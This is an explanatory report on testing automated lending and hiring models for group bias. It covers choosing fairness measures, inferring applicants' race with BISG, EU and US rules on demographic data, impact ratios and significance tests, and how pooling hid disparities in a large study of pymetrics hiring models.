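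COMPAS's racial error rates could not have resolved one legal dispute over its scores. Prisoners in New York alleged that the scores did not reflect the maturity and rehabilitation they had shown, and that this reduced younger prisoners' chances of parole. The parties settled.

Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes can produce exactly the same statistics on scores, outcomes and groups. Comparing those statistics therefore cannot distinguish the two situations, even though any reasonable observer might judge them differently. A lender that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise its error rates also risks a claim of disparate treatment.

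Fairness measures can still support or weaken a legal argument. A gap in selection rates can be evidence of disparate impact, and calibration is relevant to whether a model predicts what its owner claims. But a model that satisfies a fairness measure is not necessarily lawful.

### Choosing and recording a definition before testing

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose choosing a fairness measure in two steps. An organisation first decides what fairness should achieve in its setting, such as equal access to care or consistent treatment under a rule. It then looks for a measure that captures that aim. They argue that listing every available measure cannot replace these steps, because someone still has to judge whether the results are acceptable.

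The consequences of each kind of mistake usually narrow the choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, where the main danger is missing someone. It suggests equal false positive rates for decisions about detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. A lender with reliable repayment records has good reason to choose equal opportunity and also check calibration. An employer whose only records are its managers' past opinions of staff should give more weight to selection rates.

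People outside the organisation may see fairness differently. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked people to assess a credit model and let them choose fairness measures for each characteristic. The 26 participants who concentrated on outcomes produced 128 pairs of characteristic and measure, and only six kept the same choice across characteristics. The group was small, but the result suggests that a lender should not assume applicants want the same test for age as for sex.

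Choosing a definition also means choosing how to compare the groups' rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that even the choice between a difference and a ratio can affect the result. The lender's approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The gap sounds moderate when B's approval rate is expressed as 75% of A's, but larger when B's refusal rate is expressed as twice A's.

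All of these decisions should come before anyone sees the results. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, trained a model on US medical survey data and applied 12 fairness measures to it. Eight indicated bias against Black people and four indicated bias against White people, so a dishonest analyst could have reported only the measures that suited the client. Adding or dropping groups after seeing the results allows the same manipulation. *Fairness Hacking* recommends choosing and justifying both the measures and the groups in advance and, in the longer run, registering the plan before the analysis begins, as medical researchers do with trials.

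The lender's record might fit on one page. It would name the decision, the groups and the outcome, for example repayment in full within three months of the due date. The governing measure would be the approval rate among applicants who repay, which could differ by no more than five percentage points between A and B. The record would explain why the lender chose this measure over equal approval rates, who agreed to it and when. It would also commit the lender to publishing the other rates, whatever they turn out to be. On the figures above, the lender would pass this test, with a rate of 90% in both groups, and anyone who thought it had chosen the wrong measure could find the 80% and 60% figures on the same page.

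## Finding out which groups people belong to

The lender can complete its one-page record only if it knows which applicants belong to A and which to B. Most deployers, the organisations that use a model to make decisions, do not have this information. A car loan application records income, debts and an address, but not race, religion or disability. The lender therefore has to obtain or estimate each applicant's group before it can compare any rates.

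### Why the data are missing

Data on group membership is sometimes missing because of the law. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that US credit card and car loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not require applicants to state their race. They may ask applicants to volunteer it, if applicants understand that the answer will not affect the decision and the lender uses it only to check compliance. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, by contrast, requires mortgage lenders to report data on their applicants. Chien and colleagues note that people suing Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 could cite a regulator's analysis of those reports. A bank may therefore be able to test its mortgages for racial bias but not its car loans.

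Missing data can also keep people from learning that they have a claim. When the insurer Allstate settled a case in 2007 over allegedly discriminatory premiums, it had no data on its policyholders' race, so nobody could notify the people who might have been entitled to join.

Some companies could collect the data but prefer not to, because records of applicants' race can become evidence of a disparity and of the company's knowledge of it. Employers also worry about being accused of discrimination if they act on the data. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes a 2025 warning from Andrea Lucas, who chairs the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), that employers must not use workforce figures to justify treating employees differently by race or sex. In Lucas's view, a decision is unlawful if it is motivated even in part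 by such data. An employer that finds a disparity in its hiring software may therefore be unsure whether it can lawfully correct it.

Some people decline to say which groups they belong to. They may suspect that the answer will count against them, or feel that none of the categories offered describes them.

### Asking people

Other methods of finding out which group a person belongs to are usually judged against the person's own answer. Until late 2005, the EEOC preferred that employers judge a worker's race by sight, according to its proposed rule on employers' reports (EEOC, 2026). It then switched to self-identification and added a category for two or more races.

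The main weakness of self-report is non-response, which can hide a disparity completely. Suppose the lender surveys its 1,400 applicants after telling them its decisions. In group A, 80% of both approved and refused applicants answer. In group B, 75% of approved applicants answer, but only 25% of refused applicants do.

| | Answered | Approved, among those who answered | Measured approval rate | True approval rate |
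|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 640 | 80% | 80% |
| Group B | 220 | 180 | 82% | 60% |

The 20-point gap has vanished because whether people answered depended on the lender's decision, and only in group B. A low response rate alone would not have caused this error. If half of B had answered regardless of the decision, the lender would have counted 120 approvals among 200 people and got the correct 60%.

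The lender can at least detect the problem, because it knows what it decided for the 380 people who did not answer. It approved 220 of them (58%) and refused 160, whereas it approved 80% of those who answered. It can also work out how large the error might be. If all the approved non-respondents belonged to A and all the refused ones to B, the approval rates would be 84% for A and 47% for B. If it were the other way round, they would be 67% and 91%. B's rate could therefore be anything from 0.56 to 1.36 times A's, and a report that gave only the measured figures would be misleading.

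Asking people when they apply is better, because a refusal can't yet affect how they respond. People who expect to be refused may still skip the question.

### Using records that someone else holds

Linkage means matching applicants to an official register that already records race, usually by name, address and date of birth. Few suitable registers exist. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes that the vast majority of US states, including California, do not collect race when people register to vote. In the states that do, linkage covers only registered voters. Linkage fails more often for people who have recently moved or changed their surname, and a wrong match assigns an applicant the race recorded for someone else. If failed matches are related to both group and outcome, they distort the measured disparity in the same way as unanswered surveys.

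A third party can collect applicants' answers about their race, receive the lender's decisions and return only the approval rate for each group. The lender never learns anyone's race, but applicants have to trust the third party with it.

Secure computation reduces the need for trust by splitting each answer into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. In this example, 1 means that an applicant belongs to group B, and 0 means group A. The phone of an applicant in B picks a random number below a million, say 387,115, and sends it to the lender. It sends 612,886 to an auditor, so that the two numbers add up to 1,000,001, which ends in 000001. For an applicant in A, the total would end in 000000. The lender then gives the auditor the case numbers of everyone it approved. The lender and the auditor each add up the numbers they hold for those cases, and they combine the two sums. If the last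 six digits of the result are 000240, then 240 applicants from B got loans.

Neither side learns any individual's group unless they combine their separate numbers. The auditor must also refuse requests about very small sets of people, or about two sets that differ by one person, because the totals would reveal an individual's answer. Secure computation cannot correct for missing or false answers. Chen and colleagues gave the lack of secure protocols as a reason companies and regulators use estimates instead.

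### Inferring race from a name and address

The standard US method for estimating people's race or ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines census figures on how often people with a given surname belong to each racial or ethnic group with census figures on where members of each group live. According to Chen and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's use of BISG supported a $98 million fine against a major car lender. Chien and colleagues report that the Justice Department's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements requires a privacy-enhanced version of BISG.

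For race r, surname s and area g, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) sets out the ingredients, which Bayes' rule combines as

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the same product, added up over all races)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that 0.3% of Black people and 0.1% of white people live in the applicant's area. Of 100,000 people with the surname, 40,000 are Black and 60,000 are white, so the area should contain 120 Black people and 60 white people with that name. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 120/180, or 2/3.

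A later version, BIFSG, adds first names. If the applicant's first name is half as common among Black people as among white people, the 2-to-1 odds that the applicant is Black rather than white become 1 to 1, and the probability falls to 50%.

Both versions assume that, within each race, people's names are unrelated to where they live. Suppose Black people with this surname are concentrated in another city, and are no more likely than white people with the surname to live in the applicant's area. The right answer is then 40%, but BISG still gives 67%. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) reports that BISG's errors are strongly correlated with race and context, so an auditor cannot expect them to cancel out.

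### How labels distort a disparity

If an applicant has a 2/3 probability of being Black and a 1/3 probability of being white, an auditor can either label the applicant Black or add 2/3 to the count of Black applicants and 1/3 to the count of white applicants. Labelling is simpler but often much less accurate.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two districts of 100 loan applicants each. The richer district has 70 applicants from racial group C and 30 from group D, and the poorer district has the reverse. A bank approves everyone in the richer district and nobody in the poorer one, so it approves 70% of C and 30% of D, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only addresses, and assigns everyone to the most likely group, puts the whole richer district in C and the whole poorer one in D. The measured gap is then 100 points, because the 30 approved members of D are counted as C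 and the 30 refused members of C are counted as D. The auditor would get the correct gap of 40 points by weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to each group, so that someone in the richer district counts as 70% C and 30% D.

Weighting can fail too. Suppose the bank favours C within each district, approving 80% of C and 70% of D in the richer one, and 30% of C and 20% of D in the poorer one. In Chen and colleagues' second example, a bank favours D instead, with the two groups' approval rates swapped in each district. The table shows the gap between C and D in percentage points.

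| How the bank decides | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| By district alone | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours C within each district | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Favours D within each district | 10 | 46 | 18 |

The error in the second row is the most worrying. Weighting reduces a real gap of 30 points to 22 because the auditor sees only the average approval rate in each district, and misses how the bank treats neighbours of different races. That may be exactly what the auditor wants to find. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a large sample,

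estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance of membership and approval, among people with the same proxies) / (the group's share of applicants)

In the second row, the covariance for C is 0.021 in each district and C makes up half of all applicants, so C's estimated rate is 4.2 points too low and D's is 4.2 points too high. The covariance is zero if the probabilities take account of every input to the lending model, because people with the same inputs then get the same decision. A lender testing its own automated model can try to calculate the probabilities this way, but an outsider who has only names and addresses cannot.

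Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. The public data omit surnames, so the estimates used location alone. Labelling overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required for a label from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. In the third row of the table, both estimates are too high, so the true value does not always lie between them.

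Labels can also distort the size of a group. Ten people who each have a 40% chance of being Black should include about four Black people, but labelling each person with their most likely group counts none. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) found this pattern among 4.2 million voters in North Carolina. BISG's probabilities were well calibrated for both Black and white voters, but the labels undercounted Black voters and overcounted white ones.

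### How accurate the estimates are

BISG mislabels 15.1% of Florida voters, according to *STRATA* (2025), which proposes a rival method. Such averages hide large differences between groups. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) tested BIFSG and found it correct for 90.6% of white women and 91.9% of white men, but only 77.8% of Black women and 76.0% of Black men. It was also noticeably less accurate for Asian and Hispanic women than for men of the same groups. Much of that difference came from women who had taken the surname of a partner of another race. Leaving out surnames improved accuracy for those women but reduced it for women with partners of the same race.

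Even random labelling errors can distort the measured gap between groups. Suppose that 20% of the people an auditor labels B, and 5% of those labelled A, belong to the other group. The lender's approval rates of 80% and 60% would be measured as 79% and 64%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 15. Errors related to income or neighbourhood can widen the gap instead, as the two districts show. *STRATA* cites work by Greenwald and colleagues on small-business lending, in which proxy errors biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%. It also cites a 2026 preprint by Xin and colleagues showing that a regression using race labels can shrink measured disparities even when most of the labels are right.

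An auditor who has to use BISG should work with the probabilities it produces and check them against self-reported answers from a sample of the same applicants. The margin of error should also be wider than usual, because the census figures behind the probabilities are partly estimates. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) describes how to include that uncertainty by resampling both the cases under test and, if it came from a sample, the data behind the probabilities.

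### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They do not include sex or age, so a European lender can test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary data-protection rules. To test for bias by ethnic origin, it needs an exception, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law. Consent is a weak basis if applicants fear being denied the loan for refusing. Inferring ethnic origin from a name probably also requires an exception, because the result is still information about ethnic origin.

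As enacted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers, the organisations that build systems, to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It covered only high-risk systems, which include those that assess people for credit or jobs. The lender in this example would not have qualified if it had bought its model from someone else.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The new article keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, although the regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

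Article 4a has six conditions. The company must be unable to detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit reuse of the sensitive data and protect them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. It must control and document access. No other party may receive or access the data. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

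Article 4a's ban on access by other parties seems to rule out giving the data to an outside auditor, and it is unclear whether sending an auditor meaningless pieces of each answer would count as access. Under the deletion rule, a lender that retests its model every year may have to collect new data each time. Article 4a also does not let companies make people answer, and it does not require deployers to test, or require testing of systems that are not high-risk.

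### The end of US employers' demographic reports

Since 1966 the EEOC has required large private employers to report the race and sex of their workers by job category, on a form called the EEO-1. In July 2026 it proposed to abolish this report and five similar ones for other bodies such as unions, state governments and schools, along with the related record-keeping rules. The EEOC argued that any government requirement to classify people by race must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and that mass collection without any allegation of discrimination does not meet that standard. It added that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate against people who are not considered minorities.

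On 8 December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement for large companies, NPR reports. Lucas has said the agency can still subpoena demographic data in an investigation. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the agency, said the agency would lose a quick way to decide which employers to investigate.

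The direct loss to someone testing a hiring model is modest, because the EEO-1 counts current employees, not applicants, and so could never show what share of each group a model selected. The indirect loss may be larger if employers now stop asking about race. Before the vote, the law firm Littler (2026) wrote that many employers had asked whether they were still required, or even allowed, to collect the data, and that the answer was not simple because state and local rules also apply. Another law firm, Barnes & Thornburg, lists California, Minnesota, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York City among the places with their own reporting requirements.

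### The privacy objection

Privacy advocates can object that a file created to detect racial bias can also be used to discriminate by race. It may leak, another department may find a use for it, or a future government may demand it. Inferring race also means assigning one to people who never agreed to state it and who cannot correct a mistake they don't know about.

The usual reply is that a company without the data can still discriminate through proxies, and nobody can measure the discrimination. The European Union accepted this argument in the 2026 regulation, whose preamble calls bias detection and correction a substantial public interest because they protect people from discrimination.

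The objection to keeping a permanent record of race on every customer's file is strong, but a bias test rarely needs such a record. If a lender approves 80% of one group and 60% of another, answers from a random sample of 400 people in each group would normally measure the gap to within about six percentage points. The lender can keep those answers away from the staff who make decisions, publish only totals and delete the answers afterwards. Some risk of a leak remains, and small groups may need a larger share of their members to answer. But a lender that refuses to collect any answers cannot cite the lack of evidence of bias as a sign that its model is fair.

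## Testing whether groups are selected at different rates

Once the lender knows or can estimate which group each applicant belongs to, it can compare how often each group gets a loan. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing which decisions to count together is hard, because that choice alone can determine whether a model passes or fails.

### Deciding what to count

A tester starts by choosing which decision to examine. Suppose an employer's screening software passes 80 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, and managers then hire 20 people from each group. The hiring rates are equal, but the software rejected 30 more people from B than from A. In its employee selection guidelines, the EEOC (1978) starts with the "total selection process for a job" and usually expects employers to examine the separate steps only if the whole process disadvantages a group. A tester should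 still examine the software's step, because managers' later choices can offset a disparity the software produced.

The tester also has to decide who counts as an applicant. Someone who gives up halfway through an online test never gets a score, so a tester who counts only scored applicants can miss a disparity between groups in how often people give up.

The unit of analysis is the set of decisions that the tester counts together. For an employer it is normally one job, and for a lender it might be one type of loan.

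The guidelines compare every group with the one with the highest selection rate. A tiny group can distort this comparison. If a job has only three applicants from one group and all three are selected, their 100% rate becomes the standard for everyone else. The testing procedure of pymetrics, a company that sells hiring assessments, excluded any group that made up less than 2% of the data for a job. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues quote the procedure in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

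The result also depends on the period the test covers. In the earlier example of two equal-sized groups, the second group's approvals fell from 90% of the first group's (540 against 600) to 60% (180 against 300) when the lender raised its threshold. A test covering both periods would compare 720 approvals with 900, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and would not show the drop. A lender should therefore start a new count whenever it changes the model or the threshold. When too few people apply for the numbers to be reliable, a longer period helps, and the guidelines allow it.

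### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For the lender's group B,

impact ratio = (240/400) / (800/1,000) = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75

Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the term in the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines for a disparity in selection that an employer has to justify. The rule's legal standing is now in doubt because the Justice Department has concluded that those guidelines are unconstitutional, but the rule is still commonly used. It was written for employment, so for lenders it is only a rule of thumb.

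The guidelines do not treat 0.8 as an absolute line. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and could be due to chance, or if a special recruiting programme has made a group's applicants unusual. For example, a campaign that doubles applications from women may lower their selection rate even if the employer treats women no worse than before.

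The impact ratio is also a weak test when nearly everyone succeeds. If a lender approves 98% of group A and 84% of group B, the ratio is 0.86, although the lender refuses group B at eight times the rate of group A.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

Even a model that gives two groups the same chance will rarely select exactly the same percentage of each, just as 100 coin tosses rarely produce exactly 50 heads. A significance test measures how surprising the gap would be if the groups' chances were equal. The usual one for selection rates, the pooled z-test, begins with the selection rate for everyone together:

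p = (800 + 240) / (1,000 + 400) = 0.743

It then divides the gap between the groups by the typical size of a gap that chance would produce:

z = (s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n<sub>A</sub> + 1/n<sub>B</sub>)]

Here, s is a group's selection rate and n is its number of applicants. For the lender, z is 0.20/0.0259, or about 7.7. Testers usually call a gap statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most -1.96, which would happen in about one test in 20 if both groups had the same chance of selection. Random variation is therefore not a plausible explanation for the lender's gap.

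The impact ratio and z can give opposite impressions, depending on the number of applicants:

| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 240 of 400 | 0.75 | 7.7 |
| 20 of 40 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 |

The second row has the lowest ratio but the weakest evidence of a disparity. One more selection from B would have raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.80. If the employer had chosen 23 of the 50 people at random, it would have picked three or fewer from B about 22% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better than the z-test. The gap in the third row is almost certainly real but is only one percentage point. Testers commonly require both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant z before they flag a disparity.

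A non-significant result does not show that a model treats groups equally. With 30 applicants in each group and 15 selected from group A, the z-test does not detect a lower selection rate for group B until B's selections fall to seven, an impact ratio of 0.47. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true selection rates of 50% and 40%, a tester needs nearly 400 applicants in each group.

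A range is more informative than a pass or a fail. The 95% range for the lender's impact ratio is 0.69 to 0.82, so the lender can be confident that B's applicants have a lower chance of approval, but less confident that the true ratio is below 0.8. The range for the employer with 50 applicants is 0.22 to 1.62, which is too wide to support any conclusion.

### Testing many jobs at once

An employer or vendor that tests many jobs will get some false alarms. Among 1,000 jobs in which two groups have the same chances, about 50 will show a significant gap by luck. Also requiring a ratio below 0.8 removes some of these, mainly in jobs with many applicants.

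The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits false alarms by making the significance test stricter. Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the groups had equal chances of selection. The tester sorts the p-values from all m tests from smallest to largest and gives the one in position k a limit of 0.05 × k/m. The tester finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and treats it and all smaller ones as significant.

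Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.041 and 0.200. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. Without a correction, the first four count as significant because their p-values are below 0.05, but only the first three do with the correction. Under standard assumptions, this method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results to 5% or less.

The correction also makes the tester miss some real disparities, so whether to use it depends on the purpose. Someone estimating how common disparities are across a vendor's jobs should use it. Someone investigating one job because of a complaint has only one test to run and doesn't need it. But a tester who searches hundreds of jobs and reports only the worst one, without mentioning the search, misleads the reader.

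### Combined groups

Testing by race and then by sex can miss a disparity that falls on one combination of the two. Suppose the lender's approvals break down like this:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Group B | 90 of 200 (45%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Total | 490 of 700 (70%) | 550 of 700 (79%) | 1,040 of 1,400 (74%) |

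The disparity affects women in B almost exclusively. Their ratio is 0.56, while the ratio for B's men is 0.94. Testing by sex alone or by group alone doesn't show this, because the ratio for women as a whole is 0.89, which raises no concern, and the ratio for B as a whole is 0.75, which suggests a moderate problem for everyone in B. A search for the cause should start with women in B.

Combined groups add to the number of tests, and their rates are less certain because the groups are smaller. The highest rate among eight groups is also usually higher than the highest among four, partly through chance, so a group's ratio to the highest rate can fall even if its own selection rate stays the same.

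### How pooling hides disparities

Adding together decisions for different jobs can make a disparity disappear. Suppose an employer uses a model for two jobs:

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

The gap in each job is far too large to be luck (z is above 4), but the pooled selection rates are equal. An applicant from B who wanted the first job gains nothing from B's advantage in the second. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. Pooling the figures would hide the fact that the tool steers people towards different kinds of work.

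Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 80% for both groups and another has a rate of 20% for both. If 160 of A's 200 applicants apply for the first job and 160 of B's 200 apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 68% for A and 32% for B. The pooled ratio is 0.47, although the groups have equal selection rates within each job. The screening model did not cause this gap, but an employer might still want to know why so few people from B applied for the first job.

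Testers can reasonably combine data from several vacancies when the vacancies are for essentially the same job and use the same model and threshold, because the extra applicants make the result more reliable. Otherwise, they should calculate a separate ratio for each job, and can report the combined ratio as well.

### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much pooling can conceal. The study uses records of 4,197,168 applications that pymetrics models screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3,372,132 people and went to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them very large. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that did not let it veto the findings.

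Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish between the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role and that of random people in its database. The model then scored applicants from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Positions had about 2,400 applicants on average, so the researchers assume employers seldom looked at anyone the model did not recommend.

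The researchers first pooled all the applications and then tested each position separately. They excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They flagged a position for a racial group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
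| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Flagged before correcting for many tests | 75 (8.5%) | 136 (17.6%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Flagged after correction | 47 (5.3%) | 82 (10.6%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to positions flagged after correction | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Every group comfortably passes the four-fifths rule in the pooled data, but about one in ten of the positions tested individually disadvantaged Black applicants, even after the correction. The correction removed 54 of the 136 positions first flagged for Black applicants and nearly all of those flagged for Hispanic applicants, so the evidence of a problem is much stronger for Black and Asian applicants than for Hispanic applicants.

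Flagged positions attracted many applicants, so the 10.6% of positions that were flagged received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's summary presents the 25.9% as a share of applicants, but it is a share of applications. 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one position flagged for their group. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

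Pooling still hid disparities when only similar jobs were grouped together. In business and financial occupations, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold. But 24 of the 115 positions tested in those occupations had ratios below 0.8 and a significant gap before the correction, and about 14% remained flagged after it. The only combined ratios below 0.8 for Asian and Black applicants were in architecture and engineering, where ten positions were tested for Asian applicants and eight for Black applicants.

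The results for combined groups are harder to interpret. Positions flagged for Black women received 43.8% of Black women's applications, and positions flagged for Black men received 35.4% of Black men's, both well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. But Black women's overall selection rate was 53.0%, slightly higher than the 52.0% for Black men. Much of the increase over 25.9% probably comes from comparing each combined group with the most selected of several combined groups, which is a higher standard than the most selected of four racial groups. The researchers conclude that disparities among the combined groups resemble those among the racial groups. Sex alone made little difference, and positions flagged for women received only 0.6% of women's applications.

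Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for it, so some of the data may be missing because applicants were never asked, not because they declined to answer. As a result, the researchers could test for disparities affecting Black applicants in fewer than half of the 1,746 positions. They expect that their counts understate the number of people affected. This is likely, but nobody knows whether the untested positions had disparities as often as the tested ones.

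The researchers also assumed a cut-off of 0.5 for every employer, as the company did when it published results. Some employers divided applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others used five bands. An employer that interviewed only people in the top band used a stricter cut-off, and its impact ratio could have been quite different. The researchers had no records of whom the employers hired.

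The study also does not establish that any employer broke the law. It did not measure whether the games predicted job performance, or whether another test would have worked as well with a smaller disparity. Many of the applicants lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule does not apply. Stanford HAI's claim that these tools "increase racial bias" also goes beyond the evidence, because nobody screened the same applicants by another method.

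### Why the vendor's checks found no problem

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier examined the company's results and found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the new study does not dispute the company's arithmetic. The disagreement is over whether to combine results from different jobs. The company's researchers had reported an average Black–White impact ratio of 0.93 across about 50 jobs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so individual jobs could easily have had ratios below 0.8. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

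An outside audit of the company's code was also favourable. In the summer of 2020, Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the software calculated impact ratios correctly for five racial and ethnic groups and for men and women. The models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors also posed as a dishonest client and supplied training data designed to produce a biased model, for example by including too many White men. The software either failed to produce a model or found one that satisfied the four-fifths rule. Two of the company's data scientists had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions before releasing a model.

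The auditors also checked how the software handled missing data. Black players had more missing game results than other groups, and the software filled the gaps with the median value for all players. This was the least accurate of the seven methods the auditors tried. But when they filled the gaps in the test data with more accurate methods, the impact ratios barely changed. The model they examined satisfied the rule at most cut-offs, but not at the strictest ones.

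Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to Northeastern University, and the auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings. The later conference paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues lists four pymetrics employees among its eight authors. These ties are a reason for caution, but the auditors published their contract and budget. The conflict between the audit and the 2026 study also has a simpler explanation.

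The software tested each new model on people who had played the games in the past and had reported their race and sex. Those people had not necessarily applied for the job in question. Applicants to an investment bank may differ from the average player, and the differences between racial groups may not be the same among applicants as among players. The software also searched through many possible models for one that passed, so some models may have passed partly by luck. A model could therefore satisfy the rule in the software's test and violate it among real applicants. The company retested models every year after launch, but the auditors did not examine that process. The auditors had also agreed not to test combined groups such as Black women.

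The code audit and the 2026 study can both be right, because the audit checked whether the company followed its procedure before launch and the study measured what happened afterwards. The auditors quote the company's testing guide, which required staff to repeat the calculation for every combination of position and location. The researchers who separated the positions therefore followed the company's written method as well as the federal guidelines.

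### Rejection by every employer

Selection rates calculated one job at a time cannot show whether the same people are rejected for every job, which matters when many employers buy from the same vendor. For example, pymetrics, which screens applicants using games, kept each applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for later applications. Someone who played badly in January would be assessed on those results by every client they applied to until December.

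Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of people whom the models rejected for every position they applied to with the share expected if the decisions were independent. If position j selects a share s<sub>j</sub> of its applicants, the chance that k independent positions all reject someone is

(1 − s<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − s<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − s<sub>k</sub>)

The models rejected 41.8% of applicants on average. If every position rejected that share and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four (0.418<sup>4</sup>). The actual figure was 10%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, but that was only about 21 of 522 people. The researchers calculated the expected rates from the positions' actual selection rates, and the observed rate of total rejection was higher than expected for every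 number of applications.

The researchers found 42 models shared between companies. If one company rejected an applicant, the other company using that model was certain to do the same while the applicant's game results remained on file. But few people applied to two companies that shared a model, and most of the excess came from different models that scored the same game results similarly.

The researchers contrast this with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there roughly matched the assumption of independence. Among applicants counted as applying to four companies, 28.9% heard back from none, compared with a predicted 33.3%. But the experimenters designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, which weakens the contrast as evidence against pymetrics.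 Even employers who judged people separately and well would often reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they cannot say how much of the repeated rejection was deserved.

They also ran a simulation to test whether rejected applicants had simply chosen the wrong jobs. At their request, pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of 1,000 applicants and produced usable results for 939. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, or 11%. But if the applicant with the fewest recommendations had applied to 25 positions using randomly chosen models, the chance of being rejected for all of them would still have been about 6%.

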